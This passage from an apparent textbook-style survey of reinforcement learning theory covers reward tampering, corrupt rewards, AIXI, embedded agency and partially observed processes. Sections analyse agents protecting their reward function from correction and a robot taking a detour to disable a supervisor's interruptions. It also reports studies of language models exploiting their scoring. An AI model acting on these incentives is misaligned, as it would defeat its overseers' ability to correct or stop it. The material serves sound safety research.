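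Changing a parameter no longer raises the sum directly, because later parameters don't appear in it. But if the reward function changes, the agent's goal changes too. The agent may push rocks into the goal area for a while and then take them out to make room for diamonds. How it behaves before the change depends on whether it plans for the change.

Suppose the agent evaluates its options with its starting reward function, which gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If it avoids the user and the parameter squares, it will later deliver two rocks, worth 2 per step. If it flips the diamond parameter, it will later deliver everything, worth only 1. If it visits the user, it will later deliver the diamond, worth −1. The agent therefore avoids the user and collects rocks. This design removes the incentive to inflate the reward but gives the agent an incentive to protect its reward function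 from correction. That incentive is useful if the function is right and accidents could change it, but harmful if the function is wrong.

In an alternative design, the agent plans as if its current reward function would determine all its later actions, so it has no incentive to change the function or to protect it. In the grid, the user's square lies directly below the agent's starting square, on the way to the rocks, so the agent walks over it. The user then corrects the parameters, and the agent delivers the diamond. But the agent doesn't seek the correction. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep collecting rocks.

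An agent that is indifferent to changes in its reward function plans for a future that won't happen, which may constrain how designers can train it. It also won't protect a correct reward function from damage. Q-learning may already ignore future changes, because it estimates an action's value as if the best-looking actions will follow, whatever the agent actually does next. SARSA, a related method, learns from the actions the agent really takes, and Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some variants take the changes into account.

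Both designs assume that the reward function is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read it, an agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The function must also score states of the world and not its own future parameters. For the agent that plans for changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn something from the user's reaction. Assuming privacy keeps part of the standard model's separation between agent and environment, though the grid was meant to give some of that separation up.

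### Learning a reward that the agent cannot influence

Neither of these agents has any reason to find out what the user wants. An agent that learns its reward function does have a reason, but it may try to influence what it learns. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to infer. There are two main ways to build such a process.

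In *direct learning*, the agent tries to maximize the intended reward, which it doesn't know, and treats what the user says or does as evidence about it. Suppose the agent thinks the user is equally likely to want diamonds or rocks, with +1 for each wanted object and −1 for each unwanted one. If it delivers anything without asking, its expected intended reward is 0. If it asks, and the user's answer is right 90% of the time, then delivering the diamond after the answer "diamonds" has an expected reward of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step, and delivering both rocks after the answer "rocks" has an expected reward of 1.6. The two answers are equally likely, so visiting the user first raises the expected reward from 0 to 1.2 per step. The agent gains nothing by flipping a parameter, because it knows that it caused the flip and so doesn't treat the new sign as evidence of what the user wants.

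If assumptions like those above hold for the user's data, the only remaining incentive is to make the data more informative. This is usually welcome, but an agent could get more information by interrogating the user forcefully. The greater drawback is that the designer must specify how the user's behaviour depends on the intended reward. The agent can't learn this relationship from data within the model, because it never observes the intended reward. If the designer wrongly describes corrections as noise, the agent will ignore them. The method also treats the user's wishes as fixed, though an agent's actions can change what people want.

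The other approach uses a *counterfactual* reward function, the one that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the grid, the safe policy might be to go to the user and stay there. Once the agent has learned how the user makes corrections, it can predict that under this policy the function would reward diamonds. It then delivers the diamond and has no incentive to change the actual parameters except to learn more about the counterfactual ones.

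This means the designer doesn't have to specify how the user's behaviour relates to the intended reward. But the agent has to predict events that never happened, which requires the user's corrections to work the same way in the imagined world as in the real one. These predictions can take a lot of computation. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user wouldn't have made under the safe policy, such as an objection to something the agent has just done.

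Learning agents can prepare for several possible reward functions at once, which may make them more careful about side effects. To keep this advantage, Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches in an agent that learns its reward but ignores possible changes to the learning process. If the learning goes wrong, the user can switch the agent off without resistance.

### Rewards based on histories or beliefs

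None of these designs stops an agent from taping pictures to a camera. A reward function that depends on the agent's full history could, in principle, prevent this. The designer picks a deterministic policy that does the task, then rewards the agent only as long as its history matches that policy. In the camera grid, the agent would have to take one step up, take one step right and then stop. Such a function exists whenever a reliable deterministic policy exists, but a designer who already has the policy could install it directly. A useful history-based reward would have to detect success however the agent achieved it, which is much harder. History-based rewards also can't prevent tampering with the reward function itself, because once the agent has replaced the function, the old one no longer determines the rewards.

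Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 to base rewards on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. An agent that has taped a fake diamond to its lens can remember doing so. The image then shows a diamond, but according to the agent's *belief state*, its summary of the history so far, the real diamond is still where the agent left it. If the reward depends on this belief, the agent gets no reward for the fake.

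This works only if the agent has a reason to keep track of real diamonds. In the grid it does, because adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes and the camera shows the real squares again. An agent trained to predict its observations therefore benefits from remembering where the diamond is. If no future observation could reveal the real diamond, prediction alone would give the agent no reason to represent it.

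The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area and stores this as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and an unchanged reward function would then reward the opposite behaviour. Here too, an agent that plans for such changes may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model, while one that ignores them does not. Neither design solves the original problem of deciding what the reward function should reward.

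### When observed rewards cannot be trusted

The earlier *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) covers a broader problem, in which the observed reward may be wrong for any reason. Its examples include a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower, and a real program trained on a boat-racing game. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

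They model this with a *corrupt-reward MDP*, which adds a corruption function $C$ to an ordinary MDP. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent observes

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

$C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves it unchanged in states without corruption. An agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for its environment would, and its worst-case regret is its largest regret over all the environments it might be in.

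The impossibility result is that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent's worst-case regret can be less than half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which every state's true reward is $1-r$ instead of $r$. The corruption functions make the observed rewards identical in the two worlds, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart and behaves the same way in both. If it collects a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps in one, it collects $t - G$ in the other.

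Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can achieve in the original world. The highest total in the mirror world is $t - m$. The agent's regret is $M - G$ in the original and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$ in the mirror. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more. Since $M - m$ is the regret of the worst policy, choosing the world where that regret is largest gives the result.

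The shower might be worthless and baking cakes valuable, or the other way round. A robot that divides its time equally between them has half the maximum regret in either case, and any other division does worse in one of the two. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't surprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between true and observed rewards.

Their more informative result assumes much easier conditions. At most two states are corrupt, the agent can go to any state and stay there, and high rewards are common. The worst-case regret can still be nearly as large as possible, approaching 0.9 per step when ten states might have corrupt rewards. After exploring, the agent settles in the state it judges best, but the same observations also fit a world where that state has a true reward of only 0.1 and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1.

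This happens even to an agent that treats the observed reward purely as evidence and tries to maximize the true reward. But the result is about the worst world possible under the assumptions, so an agent with good prior beliefs about where corruption occurs could still do well on average.

The problem arises because the agent learns about a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has nothing to check the false report from the shower against. *Decoupled feedback* lets the agent receive reports about other states, for instance from a human evaluation or a story. Suppose there are two states, at most one of them corrupt, with observed rewards of 0 and 1. If each state reports only on itself, the true rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). If both states report on both rewards and agree on (0, 1), the true rewards must be (0, 1), because any other values would require both states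 to be corrupt.

With at most $q$ corrupt states, an agent can determine a state's true reward if it gets reports about it from more than $2q$ states, since the majority must be right. With two corrupt states, reports from five states are enough. A single report from a state known to be safe also suffices. Under these conditions, if the agent can always get from any state to any other, an agent that maximizes expected true reward has a regret per step that falls to 0 over time. But relying on the majority works only if corruption depends on where the agent receives a report, so it fails when a supervisor with a consistent prejudice gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

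### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

All this work describes what an agent would do if it were good at maximizing some quantity. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) objects that training with rewards doesn't generally produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. He expects trained agents to have goals other than reward.

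His argument concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. In the simplest of these, REINFORCE, a program changes the policy's parameters $w$ after an action $a$ in state $s$ by

$$\Delta w = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is a step size and $G$ is the return that followed. A positive return makes the action more likely in similar situations. The return determines the size of the change, but the policy never has to receive or represent it, and after training the policy can run without any reward at all.

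Turner illustrates this with a robot whose trainer presses a reward button when the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened button-pressing. If the robot cares about clean floors, it also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would change what it cares about.

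Turner argues that although training selects for high reward, it selects equally for everything that accompanies reward. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as much as it favours seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people don't make it their overriding aim. Turner also points out that the theorems guaranteeing an optimal policy require conditions that a real agent won't meet, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

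If an agent exploring the grid happens to step on the diamond parameter and earns 3 per step afterwards, the same update makes it more likely to step there again. In experiments in 1954, rats could press a button to stimulate their own brains. They discovered its effect by pressing it, and came to neglect food and sleep. Turner accepts that this can happen, and recommends keeping the button out of the agent's reach until the agent can foresee the consequences of pressing it.

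The strongest reply is that rewards don't always match the task during training. If the trainer sometimes rewards a floor that only looks clean, a policy that pursues reward gets more of it than one that pursues cleanliness, so training should gradually favour the reward-seeking policy. Turner's comparison with evolution shows that selection needn't produce an agent that pursues the selected quantity, but it doesn't show that such an agent is unlikely. His robot keeps its interest in clean floors only if the rewards track clean floors closely enough.

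Other critics question how much of reinforcement learning the argument covers. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question from 2024, notes that the writer gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms. A program that plans by using a model to predict rewards, then choosing the action with the highest total, does optimize reward whenever it acts. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to methods without such a model. Designers of planning programs do have to choose between the current and the future reward function, and the tampering analysis applies directly to these programs.

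Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about rewards before their reinforcement training begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore already be present for reinforcement training to strengthen. Turner wrote in 2022 that he hadn't yet analysed this case, and later accepted that it weakened his argument.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that trained language models sometimes interfere with their scoring, and more often exploit weaknesses in it. Direct changes to the reward function appear to be much rarer. Researchers can't yet reliably tell whether a model that does these things is pursuing reward or trying to appear to have finished the task, because both aims can produce the same behaviour.

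## AIXI, an ideal agent that stands outside the world it predicts

Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, in 2000. It has unlimited computing power and starts with no knowledge of its surroundings, only a preference for simple explanations. No computer could run it, but theorists use it to work out what a perfect learner would do. AIXI is completely separate from its environment, so events there can change what it observes but not the computation that chooses its actions.

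### A weighted list of all computable worlds

AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards. Each program reads the agent's actions and returns an observation and a reward after each one. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write AIXI's choice of action at step $k$, in a run that ends at step $m$, as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

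The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum covers the programs that turn the actions $a_1 \dots a_m$ into exactly these observations and rewards. The part before step $k$ has already happened, so programs that contradict the history drop out.
- $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves its weight.
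- The square brackets hold the total reward from now until the end of the run.
- The alternating sums and maxima average over what the world might do and pick the best action at each of the agent's turns, given what it will have seen by then.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12. Their weights are in the ratio four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Going right gives 0 under the shorter program and 4 under the longer one. With one step remaining, the expected reward is 1 for going left and 0.8 for going right. With two steps remaining, going left twice gives 2, but going right first gives an expected total of $0.8(0+1) + 0.2(4+4) = 2.4$, because the first reward reveals which program is true and AIXI can then choose the better action. AIXI therefore explores without a separate rule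 for exploration.

No policy has a higher expected reward under this mixture of programs, but as Demski and Garrabrant note, that is little more than the definition of AIXI. The stronger result concerns prediction. If a program has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the mixture's total log loss is at most 100 bits more than that program's, however long the future lasts. This holds even if the true world isn't on the list, but the known optimality results for AIXI's *actions* assume that it is. This is the realizability assumption from Jiang's bandit example.

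### Where the separation enters

In the formula, the program $q$ takes actions as inputs and outputs only observations and rewards. No hypothesis has to explain why the agent acted as it did, so AIXI learns from what follows an action but never from the fact that it took the action. The formula also maximizes over each later action. AIXI therefore plans as if it will keep choosing by the same formula whatever happens, because nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025, *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*).

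AIXI is also missing from its own list of hypotheses. The list contains only environments that a computer can approximate from below, with estimates that only rise towards the true probabilities. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIXI's own behaviour isn't computable even in this weak sense. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore not on the first one's list, so the first AIXI's predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth.

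### A lever that can crush the computer

Suppose an AIXI-like agent with a discount factor of 0.9 runs on a computer beside two levers. The plain lever always gives a reward of 1. The heavy lever gives 2, but each pull has a 10% chance of dropping a weight that destroys the computer before the reward arrives. In every hypothesis the agent considers, each action is followed by an observation and a reward, so none describes the agent's destruction.

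Pulling the plain lever forever is worth 10. If destruction counts as 0, the true value of always pulling the heavy lever satisfies $V = 0.9(2 + 0.9V)$, so $V \approx 9.47$, and the plain lever is better. But every heavy pull the agent survives yields a reward of 2. A short program that always returns 2 fits this record, so the agent values always pulling the heavy lever at 20 and keeps pulling. It has a 12% chance of surviving 20 pulls, and nothing it sees before the weight falls will give it evidence against this plan.

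AIXI itself is slightly better off because its list includes programs that stop producing output, so its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. They prove that, for planning, death is equivalent to entering a permanent state with a reward of 0. AIXI can therefore represent the danger of the heavy lever, although its own experience can only make it less cautious.

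Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, that the heavy lever kills it 10% of the time and that the lever is safe. The first gives it a 0.9 probability of surviving each pull and the second gives it 1, so each pull it survives multiplies the odds of danger by 0.9. An agent that is 90% sure of the danger still finds the gamble worthwhile. If it survives 20 pulls, its belief in the danger falls to 52%, and after 50 it is 4%. An agent that starts out more than 95% sure never pulls the heavy lever, so its belief never changes. Martin and colleagues prove that the odds can only fall, because the only event that would raise them is the agent's death.

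The zero point of the rewards now matters too, although it made no difference to the recycling robot. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all rewards are positive and seeks it if all are negative. Subtracting 3 from both levers' rewards makes the plain lever worth −20, while death is still worth 0. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this as a tripwire that makes an agent destroy itself once it is capable enough to do so. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also pose risks.

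An agent can learn about temporary shutdowns more easily than permanent ones. According to *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent that operators have often suspended and restarted can infer the gaps from its history, much as a person does after a coma. It can't learn anything from those gaps about a shutdown that never ends.

Suppose a technician replaces the agent's program with one that always pulls the plain lever. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its program changes, but it has one with the same effect, in which the world ignores the agent's commands after the technician's visit and returns whatever the plain lever would have given. AIXI could use that hypothesis to plan sensibly for the visit. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, claim that AIXI can't predict changes to its own source code even in principle. That is true of the code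 itself, but the claim would be too strong if applied to the consequences of changing it. However, AIXI can't confirm the hypothesis from its own experience, because after the visit a different program is running.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant use two characters to explain what a better theory would need. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head. Like AIXI, he is a *dualistic* agent. Emmy is an *embedded* agent, who lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

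They divide the study of agents like Emmy into four overlapping problems:

- *Decision theory*: what it means to choose the best action when the choice is itself a fact about the environment.
- *Embedded world-models*: how to model a world that is larger than the agent and contains it.
- *Robust delegation*: how an agent can build a more capable successor, or become one, without losing its original goals.
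- *Subsystem alignment*: how to prevent parts of the agent from pursuing goals of their own.

#### Choosing between $5 and $10

When Alexei chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note, he compares two inputs to a function. Emmy, facing the same choice, may know her own program well enough to deduce that she will take the $10. The probability that she takes the $5 is then 0, so the usual formula for the expected result of taking it divides 0 by 0.

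Using logic instead of probability can make the problem worse. Suppose an agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$". If it finds one with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let $P$ be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If the agent found a proof of $P$, it would take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of $P$ would be true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of $P$ would make $P$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem states that whenever a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds such a proof and takes the $5.

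One remedy is to make the agent occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns what each one really does. This often works, but an action taken at random can have different results from the same action taken habitually. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a woman applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read her source code. She would not get the job if her policy were to steal, even though a rare, random theft might do her little harm.

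Demski and Garrabrant argue that people take the $10 without difficulty, even when they know in advance that they will, and that no formal theory explains how. They don't expect real machines to fail by searching for proofs about themselves, so their argument doesn't depend on whether any useful program chooses banknotes that way.

#### A model that has to fit inside the world

An exact model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. Emmy can't store such a model, so none of her hypotheses exactly matches the true world. She can still make fairly good predictions, but her beliefs may never converge.

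For example, suppose she watches flips of a fair coin but has only two hypotheses, that heads comes up one time in three and that it comes up two times in three. Each head doubles the odds of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. Because the coin is fair, the odds never settle, and she becomes nearly certain of each hypothesis in turn, infinitely often.

The model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping a road that is still being built. The builders will see the map and build the road differently from what it shows, so no map can be right, however much the mapmaker knows. Emmy also faces *logical uncertainty*. A standard Bayesian agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, but Emmy might know the exact laws of physics and still lack the time to work out what they imply for tomorrow.

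Proofs cause trouble for delegation too. An agent that trusts its successors because it trusts its own proofs runs into Löb's theorem again. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares examined the problem in a model based on formal logic. As MIRI's *New paper* (2014) reports, some simple approaches let an agent put off an important task forever, because it can always prove that a later version of itself will do it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski and Garrabrant also worked.)

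### Letting the environment compute the agent

Orseau and Ring had already proposed a formal definition of an embedded agent, in two stages. In the first, the agent's code and memory are part of the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment decides which program it actually gets. In the second stage, the environment also runs the program, so the agent has only as much computing time as the world gives it. Writing $\pi_t$ for the agent's contents at step $t$, the value of a history is

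$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,[\,\gamma_t u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\,].$$

Here $\rho$ gives the probabilities of what the world does next, $u$ scores the history so far and $\gamma_t$ is a discount. Unlike the Bellman equation for the best policy, this equation contains no action and no maximum. The only choice is the initial program, which must fit within a set number of bits. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and add that the programmers are also part of the environment.

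They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells with a pattern at its centre, its "heart", and it scores 1 for every step the heart survives. Patterns called gliders can drift in from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is whichever starting square keeps its heart intact longest on average. After the first few steps, the agent may no longer have a clear boundary.

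This definition covers death, damage and repair without any special rules. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a superintelligent designer who views the world from outside and picks the best program to put into it. The designer, instead of the agent, is now separate from the world. Wyeth and Hutter worry that the definition assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves acknowledge that they know very little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in.

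### An oracle for questions about itself

Another approach keeps AIXI's structure but extends its list of hypotheses to include AIXI itself, which creates a circular problem. If two agents predict each other by simulating each other, neither simulation finishes. Adding each agent's policy to the other's list changes how both agents act, so the lists are out of date again.

A *reflective oracle*, which Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoids this circularity. It is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than $q$?", even when the program consults the same oracle. For example, a program could ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output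 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly $q$. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability one half, and there is no contradiction.

With such an oracle, theorists can define a version of AIXI whose list includes worlds with other agents like itself. Some reflective oracles are *limit computable*, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that converge on the right answers, though it can't tell when they have. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, and note that AIXI itself has no computability result as good. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power. It can predict agents as powerful as itself, but it never needs to limit its computation,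 so it remains unclear how it would treat improvements to itself.

### Predicting actions and observations together

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct change to AIXI, in which the same programs predict the agent's actions as well as its observations and rewards. They call the result *joint AIXI*. In their test environment, the reward equals the action, which is either 0 or 1.

Joint AIXI's mixture can fail to learn even that the reward repeats the action. There is an infinite sequence of actions for which the total probability it assigns to the correct rewards falls to 0. Ordinary AIXI's mixture keeps that probability above a fixed positive number, because it takes the actions as given and its list includes the short program "repeat the action". The joint mixture must also predict the actions, and no program can compute this sequence.

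Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 lets the joint mixture learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Before rescaling, the mixture assigns too little probability to both rewards, as if the sequence might stop, rather than favouring the wrong one. Martin and colleagues interpret this as joint AIXI continually expecting that it might be about to die.

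The negative result assumes that an adversary chooses the sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself. It is not known whether the positive result extends to environments with chance events.

Meulemans and colleagues built a larger theory on the same idea. Their agents consider *universes*, each specifying how both the agent and its surroundings behave. An agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence about the world it is in.

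The effect is clearest in a prisoner's dilemma between similar agents. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. An agent that treats the other player's choice as independent of its own always does better by defecting. Now suppose an agent thinks the other player is an exact copy of itself with probability $s$, and that a player who isn't a copy cooperates half the time. Its expected payoff is $1.5 + 1.5s$ given that it cooperates and $3 - 2s$ given that it defects, so cooperation is better when $s$ is above 3/7, or about 43%.

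This reasoning follows *evidential decision theory*, which recommends the action that an agent would consider the best news if it learned it had taken it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting even against a copy. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential rule partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict what follows a sequence that includes their own outputs. Modeling agent and world together doesn't require the evidential rule, since a causal reasoner could use the same universes without treating its own action as evidence.

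They do show that a preference for short programs makes such similarities more credible. If one agent takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies of it takes only slightly more, while a universe with two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000. The first universe therefore gets far more prior weight than any one universe of the second kind. Their convergence theorems require the agent's true universe to be on its list. To guarantee this, they construct an extension of reflective oracles and a new device, the *reflective universal inductor*.

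Part of the old separation survives even here. When the fully optimal version of Meulemans and colleagues' agent plans, it sets aside its prediction of its own behaviour and assumes that its future actions will follow whatever policy it picks now. Like AIXI, it therefore plans as if its current program will keep choosing its actions, even after a technician has changed that program. A simpler version looks one step ahead and uses its self-prediction for everything after that, so in principle it could foresee that it will act differently once someone has changed its program.

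### Environments that respond to the policy

An environment can also depend on the agent's policy without containing a model of the whole agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which a player draws a high or a low card with equal probability and may reveal it. An opponent then states a probability $p$ that the card is high, and the player loses $p^2$ dollars. Revealing a low card reduces the loss to zero. But if the opponent knows that the player always reveals low cards, the opponent can infer that a hidden card is high, and the player loses a dollar whenever the card is high. That policy costs 50 cents on average, while never revealing costs 25 cents. The best policy therefore keeps a low card hidden, even though this looks like a mistake once the player has seen the card.

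Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied what ordinary learning algorithms do in such settings. The name comes from Newcomb's problem. In one version, an agent can take both of two boxes or only the second. The first box always contains 1. A predictor runs the agent's policy once beforehand, and the second box contains 10 if the policy takes only that box in this run, and nothing otherwise. If the policy takes only the second box with probability $p$, that action is worth $10p$ on average, and taking both boxes is worth $10p + 1$. The policy as a whole is worth $1 + 9p$, so the best policy always takes only the second box, for a return of 10.

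An algorithm that estimates the value of each action can't settle on that policy, because it will eventually learn from its data that taking both boxes earns 1 more, whatever $p$ is. Bell and colleagues prove that such algorithms can converge only to a policy whose actions are all optimal given that the agent follows that policy. Here the only such policy is to take both boxes, for a return of 1. In some environments these algorithms normally can't converge at all, because each change of policy changes the values they are estimating.

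### Environments that change the action

The standard model also assumes that the environment carries out the action the agent chose. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) drop this assumption by adding a rule that can replace the chosen action with another, as a supervisor or a damaged motor might.

Suppose a robot can deliver a can directly for a return of 10, but half the time a supervisor makes it stand still for the rest of the run, and it earns nothing. It could instead take a detour that disables the supervisor's control, for a return of 8. If the robot includes the interruptions in its estimate, the direct route is worth 5 on average and the detour 8. If it leaves them out, the direct route is worth 10.

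Langlois and Everitt show that the learning algorithm determines whether the robot accounts for interruptions. Q-learning, trained on the actions the robot actually carried out, ignores them and takes the direct route. Methods that score whole policies by their results, such as evolutionary search, learn to take the detour. Variants of SARSA fall in between. In this case, an agent that wrongly assumes full control of its actions is safer because it has no reason to disable the supervisor.

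The result also depends on which action the designer records. If Q-learning receives the action the robot chose instead of the one it carried out, the supervisor becomes part of the environment, like a slippery floor, and the detour again gets a higher estimated value.

### When the separation does harm

Treating the agent as separate from its environment is a good approximation for most machines that engineers build. The can-collecting robot can't reach its own processor, nobody in the office predicts its policy, and no copy of it plays a game against it. Orseau and Ring call the separation a successful working hypothesis. They accept that their theory may be a step backward for narrow systems, because it obscures the loop of action and observation that engineers need to reason about.

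Designers can also often repair the model by hand. If they know that the heavy lever can crush the computer, they can add a state for that outcome and assign it a reward. Martin and colleagues' equivalence result shows that a planner needs nothing more. But this repair requires the designer to know about the danger. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings would have to discover it from indirect evidence, such as the fate of other machines, because its own record contains only the occasions it survived.

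The lever is the most serious of these failures because the agent does worse by its own standard, choosing 9.47 over 10. Newcomb's problem and the game against a copy are more disputed. The separation changes what the agent does in both, but a causal decision theorist would say that it is right to take both boxes and to defect. These cases may still become common. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, AI systems built from the same base model resemble one another as the agent and its copy do, and a designer who models each as a separate agent in a fixed environment will leave out the connection between their choices.

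## A robot with an unreliable battery gauge, modelled as a partially observed process

Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot always knows whether its battery is high or low. A real robot would have to estimate the charge from a gauge that is sometimes wrong. A *partially observed Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is an MDP whose state the agent can't see. After each action the agent gets an observation instead, and a table gives the probability of each observation in each state.

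*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) connected the theory, which comes from operations research, to artificial intelligence. Its motivating example is a robot in an office building. A corridor sometimes looks like a corner to the robot. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of a floor, but not know whether it is on the fourth floor or the seventh. If it responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it has to remember some of what it has seen and done.

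### From readings to beliefs

The agent can keep its memory in the form of a belief state $b$, which gives a probability $b(s)$ for each hidden state $s$. Updating the belief takes two steps. First the agent predicts. If it takes action $a$, the probability of ending up in state $s'$ is $\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$, where $T$ holds the transition probabilities. Then it corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule, multiplying by the probability $O(o \mid s', a)$ of the observation $o$ it received:

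$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The denominator is the total probability of the observation, and it makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the recycling robot's gauge is right 85% of the time. The battery was certainly high, the robot searched once, and the gauge now reads low. A search drains a high battery with probability 0.2, so

$$\Pr(\text{low} \mid \text{reads low}) = \frac{0.85 \times 0.2}{0.85 \times 0.2 + 0.15 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.17}{0.29} \approx 0.59.$$

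After one low reading, the probability that the battery is low is still well below 0.85, because a single search seldom drains the battery and many low readings are therefore false alarms. If the robot waits and the gauge reads low again, the probability rises to 0.89. If the gauge reads high instead, the two readings cancel and the probability returns to 0.2.

### Acting on a 59% belief

In this model, the robot can also recharge when its battery is high, for a reward of 0 and no change in level, so that the same actions are available at every battery level. A quick way to choose an action is to take the action values for a robot that sees its battery level, average them using the belief's probabilities as weights, and pick the action with the highest average.

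| Action | Value if high | Value if low | Average at a belief of 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | 16.95 | 13.99 | 15.22 |
| wait | 16.25 | 14.73 | 15.36 |
| recharge | 15.25 | 15.25 | 15.25 |

Waiting has the highest average, although it isn't the best action in either state. It avoids both the risk of a rescue and an unnecessary trip to the charger. A robot that assumed it was in the more likely state would recharge instead.

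This shortcut, called QMDP, undervalues information. The numbers in the table are calculated as if the robot will see its true battery level from the next step onwards, so they don't include any benefit from an action that improves what the robot knows. Recharging tells the robot that its battery is high, whereas waiting only gives it another unreliable reading.

This effect can reverse the ranking of waiting and recharging. Suppose the robot notices when someone rescues it, and from the next step it follows this rule: recharge if the gauge reads low, and search if the gauge reads high or the robot has just been recharged or rescued. Waiting now is then worth 13.744 and recharging 13.735, so waiting's lead shrinks from 0.11 to less than 0.01. If the gauge is right 87% of the time, waiting is still worth more under the shortcut, by 15.30 to 15.25, but under the rule recharging is worth 13.92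 and waiting 13.89.

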